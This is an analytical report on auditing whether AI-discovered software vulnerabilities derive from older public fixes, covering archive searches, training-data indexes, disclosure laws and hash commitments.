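Neither study tested bug finding. To try the curvature method on it, researchers could take an open-weight model that finds both bugs with an old public fix and bugs without one, remove the low-curvature components, and compare how much the share of bugs it finds drops in each group. A much larger drop for the bugs with an old fix would suggest that the model had been recalling those fixes. The two groups would need to be equally difficult, and researchers would need an ancestry search to put each bug in the right group.

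## What would a full audit need, and who could carry it out?

An auditor with a large batch of findings can't practically run every test on each one. It makes more sense to search the archives for all of them and run the resource-intensive experiments only on the few that still need them.

### The order of the steps

The batch should contain only real bugs, without duplicates. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidates by 2 November and confirmed 6,009 of those reviewed.

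The costs in this table are rough guesses for one finding:

| Step | What it can prove | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an ancestor | The code shares a history with older code elsewhere | Public archives | Seconds for a hash, hours for an edited copy | Missing an edited copy |
| Check for a known fix | Somebody had publicly repaired the same flaw by a certain date | Public archives and a crash demonstration | An hour or more of reading | Picking the fix for a different flaw |
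| Establish exposure | The fix, or a description of it, was in the training data | The training data | Seconds, once an index exists | Missing a reworded description |
| Read the agent's log | The agent opened the fix during the run | The full log and the files in the container | Minutes | Overlooking a repaired copy among the files |
| Run control tests or estimate influence | How much the fix raised the model's success rate, on average | The model, and for influence also its weights and training data | Hundreds of runs, or a pass over the training data | Mistaking an easy bug for a recalled one |

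The archive searches come first because the auditor needs a specific fix to look for in the later steps. For example, Anthropic could check Claude's training data for MIT's 2007 advisory, but not for something as vague as "the answer" to the FreeBSD bug. A laboratory can read the log before or after it searches the training data, since both take little effort once it has an index.

### A batch of 1,000 findings

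Suppose that an auditor has 1,000 confirmed findings. In this example, an ancestor means any older related copy in another project, including a sibling such as MIT's Kerberos code. Suppose also that:

- 300 findings have an ancestor that somebody had publicly fixed before the agent ran, 200 have an ancestor that nobody had fixed, and 500 have no ancestor in public code.
- The search finds 70% of the ancestors.
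- When an ancestor has a fix, the auditor manages to confirm it 80% of the time.
- When an ancestor has no fix, the auditor mistakes some other repair for one 5% of the time.
- For 6% of the findings without an ancestor, the search returns a similar piece of code that the auditor can't rule out.

All of these rates are invented. They lead to the following results:

| True situation | Findings | "Ancestor with a known fix" | "Undecided" | "No ancestor found" |
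|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor with a public fix | 300 | 168 | 42 | 90 |
| Ancestor without a fix | 200 | 7 | 133 | 60 |
| No ancestor in public code | 500 | 0 | 30 | 470 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 | 205 | 620 |

Most of the undecided cases have a real ancestor but no fix that the auditor could find. They stay undecided because nobody can search every copy of a file for an unannounced repair.

The remaining steps apply to the 175 findings with a known fix. Say that 150 of the fixes are older than the model's knowledge cutoff and 25 are newer. A search of the training data turns up the fix, or a description of it, for 120 of the 150. The logs show that the agent opened the fix in 15 of those 120 runs and in 5 of the 25 runs with a newer fix. The findings then divide as follows:

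| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| The agent read the fix during the run | 20 |
| The fix is newer than the cutoff, and the agent did not read it | 20 |
| The fix is older than the cutoff, but the training data show no trace of it | 30 |
| The model trained on the fix and did not read it during the run | 105 |

Only the last group needs control tests. Suppose these show that the model finds 60% of bugs whose fix was in the training data and 45% of comparable bugs whose fix was not. Without the fix, the model would lose 15 of every 60 successes, or one in four. Assuming that a fix never makes a model worse at finding the bug, about 26 of the 105 findings would have depended on it, though the tests can't identify which ones.

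The audit would therefore attribute about 46 findings to an old fix, 20 through retrieval and 26 through recall. It would be wrong for a critic to quote the 175 findings with a known fix instead, or for the laboratory to quote the 620 with no ancestor.

Reading code is the slowest part. If each of the 380 findings with a possible ancestor took two hours, one person would need 19 weeks. At the same rates, the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to software projects by November would take almost two years.

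### Why "no ancestor found" does not mean "new"

In the example, 150 of the 620 findings with no ancestor on record do have one, and 90 of those had a public fix. An auditor can correct the total for such misses by testing the search on bugs whose fixes are known. Here the search and the check together identify 168 of 300 fixes, or 56%. Dividing the total of 175 by 0.56 gives an estimate of 312, close to the true 300. The correction doesn't help with any individual finding.

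A bug can also be old without having an ancestor in another project, because someone may have already fixed it in the same program. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity of VulnCheck noticed several findings whose patches seemed older than Anthropic's reports. Garrity also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. An auditor should therefore check the program's newest version and its open issues as well as the archives.

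Finally, the idea for a finding may have come from text about unrelated code, such as an advisory for another program that follows the same technical standard.

A more accurate label would name the archives searched, the search methods and the date, for example "no ancestor in Software Heritage by file hash, 1 December 2026". Someone with a better search tool could then repeat the search.

### Three auditors

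| Question | Outsider with the archives | Researcher with an open model and its corpus | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an older public fix? | Yes, if the finding is public | Yes | Yes, even for unpublished findings |
| Was the fix in the training data? | Only a judgement of how likely it is | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent read the fix? | Only if somebody publishes the log | Yes | Yes, if it kept the log |
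| Did the finding depend on the fix? | Weak evidence, if the model is available for testing | Yes for small models, by retraining | An estimate |

Outsiders can already check some findings. For the FreeBSD bug, they can establish from public records that a fix for nearly the same code had been available for over 18 years, and that Claude probably trained on it. If the only fix is newer than the model's training cutoff, they can rule out that the model recalled that fix. But Anthropic names the affected project only when a finding's disclosure window closes, so outsiders can't yet check most of the batch.

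The published findings are also a biased sample. Anthropic withdraws a finding that turns out to duplicate a known issue, and if this happens before publication, outsiders see only its hash and date. The published findings will therefore include fewer known bugs than the model reported.

A researcher with an open model can carry out every step. StarCoder2 is a good candidate because its developers published the identifiers of its source files. For a newer model, the corpus could be The Stack v3, which Hugging Face lets anyone query without downloading all 110 terabytes. For each distinct file, the corpus lists every repository in it that contains an identical copy. It leaves out files with restrictive licences, though, and 28.3 billion of its 43.9 billion file entries have no content, mostly because the file was binary, too large or in a format the software didn't recognise.

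The results would apply to the open model and perhaps to others like it, but not necessarily to a stronger model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which may not need the old fix.

Only the laboratory that built a leading closed model can answer all four questions about it. The laboratory also has a commercial interest in the answer, so outsiders would have reason to doubt a favourable result. It could address this by giving an independent firm confidential access to the logs and a search tool for the training data. Anthropic already pays six security firms to check whether its findings are real, and could ask one of them to check where the findings came from.

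A regulator might also carry out the audit. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It would presumably use this power to enforce the AI Act, not to settle whether a bug report was original.

### The Software Heritage principles and CodeCommons

In October 2023, Software Heritage (2023) published three conditions for training models on its archive. The developer must release the model under an open licence, precisely identify the initial training data, for example by publishing the SWHIDs, and where possible let programmers exclude their code before training starts. Software Heritage says the identifiers are partly meant to let people check whether a specific piece of code was in the training data. Software Heritage (2025) reports that StarCoder2 followed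 these principles.

A company that doesn't want to follow them can collect the same public code elsewhere, as Hugging Face did for The Stack v3. A list of SWHIDs covers only code, so it wouldn't show whether a model had trained on an advisory.

CodeCommons is meant to fill some of the gaps in the archive. In its February 2025 plan, Software Heritage promised an attribution graph that links files to their repositories, authors and discussions, along with data on licences and vulnerabilities. The vulnerability data would help an audit most, because an auditor could go from a matching file to its known flaws without a separate search.

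The project was still at an early stage in 2026. In May, Di Cosmo said it had €5 million in French funding over 32 months and reported "first prototypes" of a search for code with a similar purpose, but he still described tracing a model's output to its sources as challenging. The infrastructure is further along. In a test on a 10,000-core cluster, Software Heritage reached 30,000 file reads per second. At that speed, reading all 30 billion files in the archive once would take about 12 days, so building an index of functions or fingerprints looks feasible.

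### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the large public datasets the provider used. For data collected from the web, it must name the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of domains, though small companies can list fewer domains. The obligation took effect in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce it from August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

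An auditor could learn from such a list that a developer had crawled GitHub, but not which repositories or versions it had kept. This omission is deliberate, as the Act explains that a summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" (quoted in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

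The summaries are less detailed than the rules require. A search in January 2026 found only five. By August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39, but no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, without saying which version they had used. New versions come out regularly, so an auditor would benefit from knowing which one. If Anthropic named its versions, anybody could check whether they included MIT's advisory, although Anthropic might have filtered it out before training.

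California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic kept closely to that level and left out details of specific datasets. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's statement as listing public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. An auditor could not use that statement to establish whether a particular fix was in the training data.

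xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block even this law, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by forcing companies to give up trade secrets and by compelling speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI's appeal was still open in late October.

### Should auditors be able to search the training data?

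An auditor can't answer their question from a summary of the training set, and publishing the whole set may be legally impossible. Gurioli and colleagues propose that developers who keep their data private at least provide a "queryable index" of it, which they consider a prerequisite for responsible deployment.

A simple version would accept a file's hash and report whether the file was in the training data. The archives would make it much more useful, because an auditor could use them to submit the hashes of every known copy of a fix, not just the original. Developers would have to record each file's hash before removing personal data from it. Advisories and discussions would need a text search.

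Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. xAI argues in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Even an index that only showed whether a given file was in the training data could remove much of that value, since a competitor could submit the hash of every file in Software Heritage and learn which ones were used.

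A limit on lookups would help protect the full list of training files, but not the general mix of the data. An auditor checking 40 copies of a fix for each of 1,000 findings would need 40,000 lookups. At 1,000 a day, that would take 40 days, while a competitor would need about 82,000 years to test 30 billion files. However, the competitor could look up a random sample of 1,000 public Rust files and estimate what share of public Rust code the developer had used, to within about three percentage points. To protect the mix as well, the developer would have to restrict the index to auditors who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

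Privacy is easier to protect, because a hash lookup returns no text. A text search is riskier because it could return private data. Hugging Face warns that the full version of The Stack v3 may contain e-mail addresses, passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service). A developer could remove these from the searchable copy, as Hugging Face did for its training version.

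There are also two security risks. Somebody who knew which sites a developer trains on could plant malicious examples there, though this risk already exists for any model with public training data. And an auditor who looks up the fix for an unpatched bug gives the index's operator a hint about where the bug is. Waiting until the program has a patch would avoid this.

Outsiders would also need some assurance that the index was complete. They could test it by looking up long, distinctive passages that the model reproduces word for word. If many of them were missing, the index would probably be incomplete. Even a complete index would show only what the model had been exposed to, but most audits of closed models now have to stop at that step.

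### What a hash commitment can prove

Anthropic already publishes one kind of evidence about its unpublished findings. For each one, it writes the details in a fixed format, computes a hash with the standard function SHA-3-512 and posts only the hash on a public ledger. When the disclosure window closes, it posts the details too. Anyone can then hash the details again, and if the result matches the posted hash, the details have not changed since Anthropic first hashed them. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

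This method, called a hash commitment, can prove that a report existed by the time an outsider first saw its hash. Suppose a hash appears in June, the project fixes the bug in July, and Anthropic publishes the matching report in September. The agent can't have copied the July fix. It might still have copied a fix from 2007, and the commitment is no evidence either way.

The dates on the ledger don't reliably show when each hash was computed, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the hash. For example, Anthropic lists the FreeBSD bug as committed on 20 March 2026, but the hashed text includes a creation time of 14 May. Unless somebody entered a future date, nobody could have computed that hash before 14 May.

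The dashboard dates from about 22 May, judging by a mailing-list message sent the next day (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Nearly three weeks later, Garrity still couldn't find the FreeBSD bug's CVE number on the ledger, although Anthropic gives 2 June as the publication date. He may have missed the entry, since only 14 findings on the ledger showed a CVE number at the time. The discrepancy doesn't matter here because FreeBSD's own advisory proves that the report existed by 26 March. For a bug without such a record, Anthropic could keep the ledger in a public Git repository, so that Software Heritage's visits would provide independent dates.

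The hashed details include the project, the location of the bug, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The field for the commit that the model examined is empty for the FreeBSD bug. The format has no field for the model's name, its knowledge cutoff or the agent's log, so even a perfectly dated commitment can't show how the model reached the finding.

Anthropic could easily add hashes of the agent's logs. The format already includes a hash of the file that demonstrates the bug, and a log's hash would work the same way. If Anthropic later released the log, outsiders could check that nobody had edited it since the hash was recorded. Anthropic would have to record a hash for every run on the program, because otherwise it could run an agent a hundred times and record only a log in which the agent never opened an old fix.
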